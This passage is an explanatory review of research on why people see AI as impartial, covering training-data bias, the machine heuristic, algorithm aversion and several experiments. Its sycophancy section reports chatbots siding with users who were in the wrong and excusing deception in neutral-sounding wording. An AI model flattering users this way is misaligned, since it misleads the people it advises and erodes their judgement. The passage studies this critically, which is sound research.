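# Perceived Objectivity of AI and Trust in Outputs Shaped by Biased Training Data

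## What objectivity, bias and trust mean here

Perceived objectivity is the belief that a system judges without bias, whether or not it does. People hold this belief about many kinds of machines. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems learn from data that people produced, and some cultures and groups supply far more of that data than others. Skew here means an imbalance of this kind, in the data or in the system's outputs. Psychologists, computer scientists, historians and philosophers who write on the subject do not always mean the same thing by "objective", "biased" or "trust".

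A recruiter might use AI software to rank two hundred applications for one post. The recruiter knows that colleagues have favourites, since one prefers graduates of their own university and another owes a friend a favour. The software has no such ties, so the recruiter assumes that the ranking is impartial and starts phoning applicants from the top of the list.

### Three senses of "objective"

The recruiter's assumption runs together three things that "objective" can mean:

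- the software applies the same procedure to everyone;
- it has no personal motive, such as a cousin to help or a grudge to settle;
- it has no particular standpoint, a standpoint being the set of assumptions, values and examples that a judgement takes as normal.

The recruiter has fair grounds for believing that the software applies a uniform procedure and has no motive, but neither is a reason to think that the list lacks a standpoint. Suppose the software adds a point for every year of unbroken employment. Every applicant faces the same rule, and nobody bends it for a friend. The standpoint lies in what the rule counts. It treats a career without gaps as the normal career, so people who stopped work to raise children or nurse a parent end up lower on the list. Nobody has to write such a rule on purpose, since software can learn it from a firm's past hires.

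*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on what "algorithmic bias" can mean, uses an even simpler rule, alphabetical order. Conference organisers who split the registration queue by surname treat everyone fairly, because each queue gets the same service. In other settings the same rule could amount to racial discrimination, for example if a recruiter interviewed only the first twenty names in the alphabet. Surnames in different ethnic groups cluster at different letters, so the first letter can act as a proxy for race. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020) sets out the terms fairness researchers use for this distinction. Procedural fairness means an algorithm processes everyone's data in the same way, whatever their gender or ethnicity, while outcome fairness concerns how evenly the results fall across people and groups.

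The people who build a machine have purposes, even if the machine has no motives. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives the example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. If the designers give it the types and places of past crimes, it produces one map. If they add the financial value of the damage, the hot spots move to business districts and financial centres. The software calculates both maps impartially, but someone has to decide which calculation to run.

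Philosophers use Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" for a conception of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* considers science's chances of reaching such a view fairly slim, though measurement gets part of the way. A day in Durham may feel hot to a local and cold to someone from Mexico, but both will accept that it is 21°C. Even a thermometer, though, relies on an assumption about how its fluid expands with heat, and mercury, air and water give different readings between the freezing and boiling points.

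Feminist standpoint theorists such as Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding go further, arguing that all knowledge comes from a particular perspective and that the perspectives of underprivileged groups can reveal things that others miss. Critics reply that class, race and gender have little to do with the content of physical theories. Whichever side is right, people with different outlooks can agree on a temperature, but who counts as "the best applicant" on the recruiter's list depends on what the employer values.

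### Where the ideal came from

People looked to machines for impartiality before computers existed. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces one form of this habit, called mechanical objectivity, to the second half of the nineteenth century. Its evidence comes from scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books that taught anatomists or botanists what a typical organ or plant looks like. Earlier atlas makers took pride in choosing and interpreting their specimens, but their successors came to distrust their own judgement and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Machines did not tire and had no theory to defend, and they offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

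Somebody still had to choose which liver to show as the standard and from which side, though, and those choices made the late nineteenth-century atlas makers anxious. Daston and Galison also argue that mechanical objectivity is only one of several ideals that have merged over time under the word "objectivity", which people now use for reliable results, correct procedure and emotional detachment. That would help explain why the recruiter's inference feels so natural.

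The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and again in the essay *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), that institutions facing distrust turn to impersonal methods such as numbers and fixed rules. His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Electricity companies and railways, which saw the Corps as a competitor, sent representatives to Congressional hearings to attack its figures.

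The Corps faced worse trouble from inside the government. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, each calculated the benefits of a large dam by its own method and got contradictory results. The open fight lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. The Corps worked toward uniform rules because powerful opponents would no longer accept its judgement, not because it had set out to quantify everything.

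Such rules can leave out information. Porter recounts that in the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on a professional's interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence and pressed for standard categories anyway. Jerome Ravetz (1997), reviewing Porter's book in *In Numbers We Trust*, drew the general lesson that trust in numbers may depend less on how solid they are than on what experts and their clients need.

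A company that faces complaints of favouritism has the same reason to want a ranked list, whether or not the list is any good. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that machine outputs can also gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. If recruiters must justify in writing every departure from the ranking, for example, the ranking will influence hiring whatever they privately think of it. However, Porter's cases concern institutions under pressure and do not show what an individual believes on seeing a machine's output.

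### Bias as error and bias as unequal treatment

Bias can mean systematic error in the statistical sense, where results repeatedly miss the truth in the same direction, or unequal treatment of groups in the social sense. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction about training data. They call data statistically biased when it systematically fails to match the world as it currently is.

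Mitchell and colleagues' running example is software that predicts whether an arrested person will commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial. The software learns only from people whom judges did release, so the sample is unrepresentative. It also counts re-arrests in place of crimes, so a group that the police arrest more readily will look more criminal than it is. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias from mismeasurement, but crime rates would still reflect social arrangements, including what the law defines as a crime. Mitchell and colleagues call this remainder societal bias.

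A case from American health care shows that one of the two senses can apply without the other. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to select patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, because sicker people were expected to cost more. Its predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, but at any given risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. They had less access to care, so less was spent on treating them. As Kusner and Loftus (2020) observed in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, treatment that people cannot get is by definition cheaper. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

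The algorithm's cost predictions were equally accurate for both races, but they were a flawed guide to illness, which was what the health systems cared about. A common check for bias compares a system's accuracy in two groups. This algorithm would have passed if the checker had measured how accurately it predicted costs.

Later work has looked for ways to catch such a mistake early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible prediction targets, including total costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify the target that produced the least bias. The method still depends on someone suspecting the target and proposing an alternative.

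Some scholars think the statistical definition of bias gets too much attention. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that it leaves out the harm that errors do and the social conditions behind them. The paper cites an algorithm of the Austrian public employment service, where "gender bias" meant amplifying existing discrimination against women as well as a statistical error. One person may call a system unbiased because its predictions are accurate while another calls it biased because it passes on an old disadvantage, and both may have their facts right. "Skew" is a useful term partly because one can measure a lean in the output before deciding whether it is an error or an injustice.

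### How a language model is trained

The recruiter's software may well contain a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers build these models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Given the opening of a passage, it uses a huge set of adjustable numbers to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the word the writer actually used becomes slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not that was true or fair, and people who wrote little have little influence on what it learns.

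A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training by showing the model examples of good answers, collecting ratings of its own answers, and adjusting it toward the ones that scored well. Some ratings come from other AI systems, but the common methods have depended heavily on human annotators, who typically see two or more answers and mark the one they prefer.

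*Label from Somewhere* (2026) criticises the way developers use these judgements. Annotators often work through dozens of small tasks, and the method assumes that one answer is preferable regardless of who is choosing. The resulting systems approximate what "most people" prefer and can miss what a particular community values.

The three senses of "objective" apply here much as they did to the point given for unbroken employment. The model uses the same trained numbers to process every application, and it has no personal ties to any applicant. But its standard for a strong application still comes from people: the writers of the training text, the annotators who compared answers, and the developers who chose the text and the annotators.

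### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually credit John Lee and Katrina See with distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of others' actions. Reliance is what a person does with the advice. The recruiter trusts the software if they expect it to rank people well, and relies on it if they phone the people it ranked highest.

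Trust and reliance often go together, but neither guarantees the other. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who seek health information from language models, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it. Surveys asking whether people trust AI are therefore weak evidence of how they will use its advice.

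Reliance is also hard to infer from behaviour alone. The recruiter might have picked the same five people without the software, so agreement with the list doesn't show that it influenced the choice. Researchers need to know what a person would have chosen unaided, or to compare people who saw different advice.

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong or biased. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations invented by a language model. That error was easy to establish because the cases did not exist. Hiring has no comparable way to check for the right answer, so a recruiter who follows a skewed ranking may never find out that it was skewed. Underreliance is the opposite failure, ignoring good advice.

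One mechanism behind overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated suggestions and overlook contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as when a recruiter invites the top-ranked applicant although the CV plainly lacks a required licence, and errors of omission, such as when the recruiter misses a strong applicant because the software never flagged them.

Trust is not a fault in itself. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how good the system's output is in each case. For example, the recruiter might sensibly trust the software to check for a licence but doubt its rating of who would "fit in". Inflated trust is higher than the system's accuracy and fairness justify.

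The worry about AI's perceived objectivity rests on two claims, that people believe machines are impartial and that this belief makes them follow skewed outputs more than they should. Either claim could be true without the other. A recruiter might think the software is impartial and still read every CV, or might think it is no fairer than a colleague and follow it anyway because there are two hundred applications and no time to read them. An experiment in which people accept biased hiring advice establishes the second claim only if it also shows that they accept the advice because they believe the machine is impartial.

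## Why people expect machines to be impartial

A recruiter who trusts a ranking because software has no favourites is relying on general beliefs about machines. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested several of these beliefs: that machines are accurate, that they disregard who is in front of them, and that they reason without feeling. Two other explanations are less specific to machines. People may assume that something has no point of view when its point of view is only unlabelled, and they may mistake agreement for a neutral verdict. One person can make all of these inferences at once, but each is mistaken for a different reason.

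### A shortcut about machines

The best-known explanation comes from S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University. He argued in 2008 that features of a web page trigger mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which people use to judge much of what they see online. One of these is the machine heuristic, the assumption that something is accurate and unbiased because it comes from a machine. The shortcut affects readers only if they notice that the source is a machine, believe that machines are generally accurate and unbiased, and apply that belief to the item without looking much further.

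The mental shortcut of assuming that machines are impartial works well for pocket calculators, but it goes wrong when people apply it to other kinds of machines. A calculator's accuracy at sums is no evidence that a language model, which learned from what people wrote, will describe a strike or a religious custom fairly. People who rely on the shortcut also treat accuracy and impartiality as the same thing. The American health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted costs accurately but still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

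People associate machines with faults as well as strengths. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale that measures how strongly a person believes in the machine heuristic. They also identified six sets of words that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone who thinks machines are fair may also think they are rigid, and which trait comes to mind probably depends on the task.

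Researchers have often tested the heuristic on news, typically by showing everyone the same article and changing only the byline so that some readers believe software wrote it. *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic* (2025) notes that such experiments have had mixed results, with readers favouring the machine in a 2014 study and the human in a 2018 study, and a 2020 study finding mostly no difference.

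One reason for the disagreement is that "credibility" covers several judgements, and a source can rate well on one and badly on another. In *Can AI become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased. *Machine Authorship In Situ*, an experiment with 355 participants that predates ChatGPT, also found that machine-written news seemed more objective but its writer seemed less expert.

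The effect of a machine byline also depended on the publisher. The articles in *Machine Authorship In Situ* dealt with Obamacare, LGBT rights and refugee admission, and carried the name of either the *New York Times* or Fox News, which the participants trusted less. A bot byline made the news seem more objective under the *New York Times* name, but under the Fox News name it made the writer seem even less trustworthy and expert. Perhaps readers reasoned that somebody at the outlet had set up the bot.

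Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, measured how strongly 233 people believed in the machine heuristic and showed them a short tweet on the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. The tweet made a factual claim that was either accurate or inaccurate. Participants who believed more strongly in the heuristic found what they saw more credible, objective and accurate, and less biased. The label "human" or "AI" made no significant difference in the full sample. It mattered only among participants who held the heuristic strongly, in an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

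This pattern is odd. If people consider a bot objective because it is a machine, that belief should not raise their ratings of a human journalist. People who agree that machines are accurate may simply trust everyone more, or rate everyone more generously. Jung and colleagues measured the belief without trying to change it, so their experiment cannot rule this out. They suggest that people now recognise the label without letting it sway them, which they call the "evanishing effect", but a single experiment cannot show such a change over time.

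Another recent experiment found even less evidence of the machine heuristic. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) tested fact-checks of a political influencer's post about a news outlet, with 526 participants. A fact-check credited to AI was no more effective than one credited to a human, even among people who believed strongly in the heuristic. Participants' judgements depended instead on whether they identified with the influencer.

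The average effect of an AI label could also be small because people hold beliefs about machines that pull in opposite directions. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested this idea with 291 American adults, who saw six news headlines in simulated social media posts. Participants learned that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had checked the posts. They also saw one of three kinds of explanation for a "false" verdict:

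- a reference to information that contradicted the post;
- a note about suspicious wording or unusual phrasing;
- no explanation at all.

Participants trusted the AI and the humans about equally, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. Trust depended on which beliefs the display brought to mind. The belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person raised trust in the AI, while the belief that it lacks human judgement lowered it. Participants were more likely to think of this lack when the system based its verdict on evidence rather than wording, although they understood the evidence-based method better. Understanding what the machine had done seems to have reminded them of what they think machines do badly.

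The experiment split 291 people across six conditions, or about 49 per group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. Still, opposing beliefs would explain why earlier studies that compared only average trust got such inconsistent results. Sundar, who also worked on this experiment, thinks the negative belief is out of date too, because he believes AI can be much better than people at efficiently sifting evidence from many sources.

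Researchers can infer little about how someone will react to a system from the fact that it is a machine. The reaction may depend more on the person's specific beliefs about what a machine takes into account when it judges people.

### Rules that ignore who is being judged

A human interviewer may react to an applicant's face or accent, and many people assume that software does not. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that when a decision left women or racial minorities worse off, people were less likely to see it as biased if an algorithm had made it than if a human had.

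Bonezzi and Ostinelli trace the difference to a belief that algorithms "decontextualize" decisions, applying their rules blindly and neglecting individual characteristics. People who hold this belief infer that an algorithm treats everyone equally and is therefore unlikely to produce biased results.

Machines often have clues to an applicant's sex, class or ethnicity. A language model that ranks applications may read the whole CV, including the applicant's name, school, clubs and address, and any of these can hint at such traits. Deleting these details would not make the ranking impartial, because a rule that awards a point for unbroken employment can push mothers down the list without any information about sex. People are wrong to assume that applying the same rule to everyone guarantees impartial results.

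Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that mistakenly believing algorithms are impartial leads people to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and makes them less willing to act against outcomes that may be discriminatory. Suppose that far fewer women than men get through the first round for an engineering job. People who think an impartial procedure made the selection can't attribute the gap to a manager's prejudice, and the most obvious remaining explanation is that the women were weaker candidates. This may also help explain the finding reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

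Bonezzi and Ostinelli found the same asymmetry even among members of stigmatised groups, who might be expected to spot discrimination most quickly. These people also have the most reason to distrust the human decision-makers with whom algorithms are compared. Pethig and Kroenung (2022) started from the same idea in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, which reports three studies with 1,107 participants. They argue that women often experience bias in human decisions and may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation.

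Job applicants can reasonably hope that software will treat them more fairly than a person would, even if they don't believe it is impartial. A woman who has met several hostile interviewers might prefer to be assessed by software she knows nothing about. When an applicant tells a researcher that she prefers an algorithm to a prejudiced manager, the researcher learns only that the manager seems worse to her.

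Newer work has not settled how disadvantaged groups react to discriminatory algorithms. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026), which combines existing data with four experiments, describes earlier evidence as conflicting. Some findings suggest that people from groups such as racial minorities may not respond negatively in some circumstances, and others suggest the opposite.

The belief that blind rules cannot discriminate also gives sellers of hiring software an easy argument. A company can truthfully advertise that its product applies the same criteria to every applicant and never sees a photograph. A buyer who holds this belief will take the claim as a promise of unbiased results, although it describes only the procedure. To learn about the results, the buyer would have to compare how many applicants from each group get through and check whether the criteria relate to job performance.

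### Reason without feeling

People often think prejudice comes from emotions, such as dislike of strangers, loyalty to friends, or fear of anyone who seems different. By that reasoning, a decision-maker without emotions could not be prejudiced. Robots in fiction tend to encourage this idea, since they either lack feelings or struggle to understand the feelings they develop.

Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, tested whether people see AI as basing its decisions on reason. They asked 100 online participants to rate either "a typical person" or "AI" on a scale from 1 (decisions based largely on feeling) to 9 (decisions based largely on reason). AI scored 8.35 on average, while the typical person scored 4.33, slightly on the feeling side of the midpoint.

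A single scale from reason to feeling doesn't let people rate a decision high on both, though it can involve plenty of both. Vijayakumar and colleagues therefore asked another 101 people to rate each separately, then subtracted the reason score from the feeling score. Scores could range from −8 (pure reason) to 8 (pure feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and the typical person 1.68, so the contrast did not depend on the first question's format.

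To see whether the belief changes behaviour, they used the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should therefore accept any offer above zero, but in practice many people reject offers they find insulting.

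Every participant in this experiment received the same offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, with 90 cents for the proposer. Some believed that the proposer was another person, and others believed it was a recently developed AI. The experiment used real money and had 626 participants after exclusions.

| Supposed proposer | Accepted 10 cents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 153 of 311 | 49.2% |
| Human | 118 of 315 | 37.5% |

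Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that people accepted offers more often because they saw the AI as rational and responded by thinking in a more calculating way. Participants' ratings of the proposer were statistically consistent with this account. However, they gave these ratings after deciding whether to accept, so some may have adjusted them to fit their decision. The belief was also much weaker here than in the survey. The AI proposer averaged −1.27, whereas AI in general had scored −5.78 on a similar measure. The questions were worded differently, but people may also see AI in general as more rational than a particular system that offers them 10 cents.

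The gap could have other explanations. Turning down the offer means giving up 10 cents to punish the proposer, and people may see little point in punishing a machine that cannot mind being punished. They also might not expect a machine to know or care what counts as a fair share. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge such possibilities and suggest a comparison with a human proposer described in the instructions as highly intelligent or devoid of emotion. If people accepted that person's offer as often as the AI's, perceived rationality would be the likely cause of the gap.

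People can firmly believe that AI is rational without believing that it is fair. In the game, for example, a proposer who reasons only about money has good reason to keep 90 cents. Participants rated how much the proposer relied on reason and feeling, but not whether it was impartial, so the experiment supports the claim that people see AI as unemotional, but not that they therefore see it as unbiased.

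A machine's lack of emotion doesn't make it impartial, because emotion is only one source of bias. Computer scientists define a rational AI agent as one that selects the action expected to do best on some performance measure, given the available information. Somebody has to choose that measure, and bias can enter through the choice or through the information. The American health care algorithm had no emotions, but its designers had given it a poor goal.

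### The unmarked default

In the beliefs described so far, people think machines are impartial because they lack something, whether favourites, knowledge of the applicant or feelings. People may also give AI a social identity, but one they are used to treating as no particular identity. For example, English-language news reports may mention a person's race only when the person is not White. Where this is the habit, a White point of view can seem neutral because nobody names it.

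Monica Gamez-Djokic of Purdue University and Adam Waytz of Northwestern University ran five main studies and eight supplementary ones to test whether people assign AI a default racial identity. Dolan (2026) describes the work in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. In the first study, 459 American adults, in equal numbers White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino, chose from a list the racial or ethnic group they associated with each of six technologies, including chatbots, robots, self-driving cars and AI in general. On average, they chose "White" for 72% of the technologies.

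A list that offers only racial groups forces people to name one. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz therefore asked another 465 adults the same question with an empty text box instead of the list. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were "White", or about 53% of all answers. The association was still common but clearly weaker than the list results suggested. In a supplementary study with a "no race" button, people who chose a race were again more likely to choose White.

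Both main studies found the pattern regardless of participants' own racial background. However, the question itself brought race to mind, and someone typing a request to a chatbot may not be thinking about race at all. The results show which race people choose when asked, but not how often they think of race unprompted.

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz offer two reasons why people associate AI with Whiteness. In Western cultures, Whiteness is often an unstated default, and stereotypes link it with status, technical skill and intelligence. People may also be guessing who programs AI, who uses it and whose knowledge went into its training data. Participants in Japan and India likewise tended to associate faceless AI with Whiteness. Guesses about AI's builders and training data seem to explain this better, since White people are not the everyday default in either country.

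The association correlated with greater trust in AI recommendations. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also varied how they described a system's training data. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from White adults. They also gave the more demanding work to systems whose training data had no stated racial origin.

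Assigning easier work is a judgement about ability, so it is only indirect evidence about perceived impartiality. Judgements of ability and impartiality may be connected, since many American studies have found that people judge White speakers more objective and more competent than non-White speakers who deliver the same message. If people judge AI in a similar way, their error is to assume that a system has no standpoint because nobody has said whose standpoint it reflects. Some participants may even have guessed correctly that White people supplied much of a system's training data. If standpoints affect what people notice, that would be a reason to ask what the system leaves out, yet the association with Whiteness was linked to more trust.

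### Agreement that sounds neutral

A chatbot's answers can also strengthen the impression that it is impartial. Someone who describes a quarrel to a friend and hears "you did nothing wrong" will take the friendship into account. The same answer from a chatbot may sound like the judgment of an outsider who has weighed the facts, because the chatbot has no friendship to protect.

Chatbots, however, tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Post-training adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Training can therefore make a chatbot take a user's side without any ordinary motive, so the lack of a motive doesn't show that it is impartial.

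Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how strongly 11 models in use that year tended to side with users. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts.

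The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In one, 804 American participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

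Participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI. Some described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", or praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". Such remarks appeared in 7% of the reflections on sycophantic AI and 8% of those on non-sycophantic AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are low partly because nobody had asked participants about objectivity. The percentages do not measure how common the belief was, because they leave out anyone who thought the AI was neutral but did not write it down.

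In the live chats, neither the supportive nor the critical version of the model was neutral, because its instructions had settled its view before the chat began. Yet participants, unprompted, described advice that supported them as neutral about as often as advice that criticised them. If people could recognise neutrality from a conversation, they should not have described either version that way.

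Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) suggests that the wording of AI models' answers hides their flattery. The models rarely told users outright that they were "right", and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" but excused it as coming from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

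Tone cannot be the whole explanation, though detached language may stop users from noticing flattery. In the experiment with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, chatty version of the reply and others a machine-like one. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise and put things straight, and the style made no significant difference to either effect.

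When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they added an experiment with 801 people. Everyone read an AI-written reply in the machine-like style, but some believed a person had written it. Participants trusted the reply less and thought it was lower in quality when it was labeled as AI-written. Even so, sycophantic replies made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and these effects were about the same size under either label.

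Sycophancy swayed participants more when they rated the adviser as more objective, whether they believed it was a person or an AI. This fits the claim that perceived impartiality leads people to follow skewed advice, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who have just been persuaded have reason to call the adviser objective. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how objective the adviser seems to participants before they read its reply.

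## When people do not see machines as fairer

Many people believe that machines are impartial, but not in every situation. In some experiments, participants judge a machine to be less fair than a person who made the same decisions. In others, they choose a machine to decide for them and then rate its decisions as less fair than a human's.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The older debate was about whether people use machines' advice, not whether they think it is fair. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose human judgement over an algorithm, even when the algorithm performs better. One explanation from that work, as summarised by Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, is that people react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's.

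In contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on the task and on what they have seen the machine do. Castelo and colleagues argued in 2019 that people trust algorithms more for tasks they see as objective than for those they see as subjective. People might accept an algorithm's forecast of how popular a song will be, but not its plan for a wedding. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 studies and found that people regularly preferred to rely on humans. This preference was stronger after people had watched an algorithm fail, when the task was subjective or moral, and among experts.

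Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add that the term "algorithm aversion" has "softer" uses, such as for people who prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better. These people may have good reasons, whereas someone who refuses an algorithm they know is more accurate gives up accuracy.

People's aversion to algorithms or appreciation of them is a poor guide to how fair they think algorithms are, because they also have other reasons to accept or refuse them. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law article, found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choice. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a similar result from Radboud University in the Netherlands, where objections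 to algorithms that are common in public debate disappeared when people faced concrete choices and looked for the best outcome.

### Identical loan decisions

To test perceived fairness directly, Mok and colleagues showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, one at a time, each with a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay. Each participant read that either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model" had made the predictions. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid and then rated how fair the prediction was.

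Everyone saw the same ten applicants, five men and five women. Eight had repaid, but the predictor wrongly expected four of those eight to default. In the unbiased version, those four were two men and two women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the predictor expected no woman to repay.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. They also found the model harder to understand, although both groups had the same information. The largest gap, about half a standard deviation, was in whether they thought their own bank should use the predictor. By the end, participants had about as high an opinion of the biased analyst as of the unbiased model.

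Before the first mistake, participants rated the model and the analyst about equally, but afterwards they rated the model lower. In the biased version, the first mistake lowered the model's fairness rating significantly more than the analyst's, while in the unbiased version the two ratings fell by similar amounts.

Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a machine more harshly than a human analyst for biased mistakes. The timing makes this less certain, because after one mistake a participant has seen only one woman wrongly turned down, which is weak evidence of a pattern. Participants' final comments are better evidence that some of them noticed the bias. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. Two participants who had seen the biased analyst praised the analyst as fair.

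The experiment was small, with about 45 people in each of its four groups, and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance. It also gave participants information that people rarely have. A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and recruiters have the same problem with the candidates they reject. If people judge a machine harshly only after seeing its mistakes, many users of real systems will never do so.

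### Moral judgements that people attribute to AI

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) report more recent evidence of a bias against machines. They asked 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, to respond to short scenarios. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, while others were dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Each response was a yes or no with a written justification.

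Another 153 people then read the responses, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI responses came from the older version of the model and 71% of the time with the newer version.

Participants agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, in both moral and non-moral scenarios. When responses were compared by who had actually written them, participants agreed more with the human ones in scenarios without moral stakes, but more with the AI's in dilemmas like the footbridge dilemma, where the person choosing has to do the harm personally.

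Participants judged for themselves who had written each response, so their beliefs about authorship could have affected their agreement, or the reverse. Someone who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it. The results for the bridge-type dilemmas fit this explanation, since participants tended to attribute the justifications they found acceptable to people, including ones the AI had written. To show that believing a machine wrote a response lowers agreement with it, researchers have to assign the label themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did when they found that an AI label lowered trust in the same advice.

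People can also disagree with an answer without thinking it biased. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits, for example by counting the lives saved. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect this reasoning from an AI. Counting every life equally is impartial in one sense, so some participants may have rejected these answers partly because they were impartial.

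### Choosing an algorithm without thinking it fairer

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found that people may also choose a machine for reasons that have little to do with bias. Their online experiment had 212 participants from a German university's subject pool, almost all of them students. Participants earned tokens, worth real money, from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. They then formed pairs, and a decision-maker could redistribute the tokens within each pair. No single split was correct, since one person might think it fair to share everything equally and another to let people keep what they had earned through effort.

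Each participant chose between an algorithm and an uninvolved person told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people surveyed beforehand. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, about 76% of those people had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did so with the same probability.

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether people choose algorithms to avoid favouritism. They first asked everyone, including the human decision-makers, which of two paintings they preferred. In one version of the experiment, these preferences stayed secret. In the other, the pair and the decision-maker could see them, so the decision-maker might favour the person with the same taste. If people choose algorithms because they are impartial, more people should choose them when the preferences are visible.

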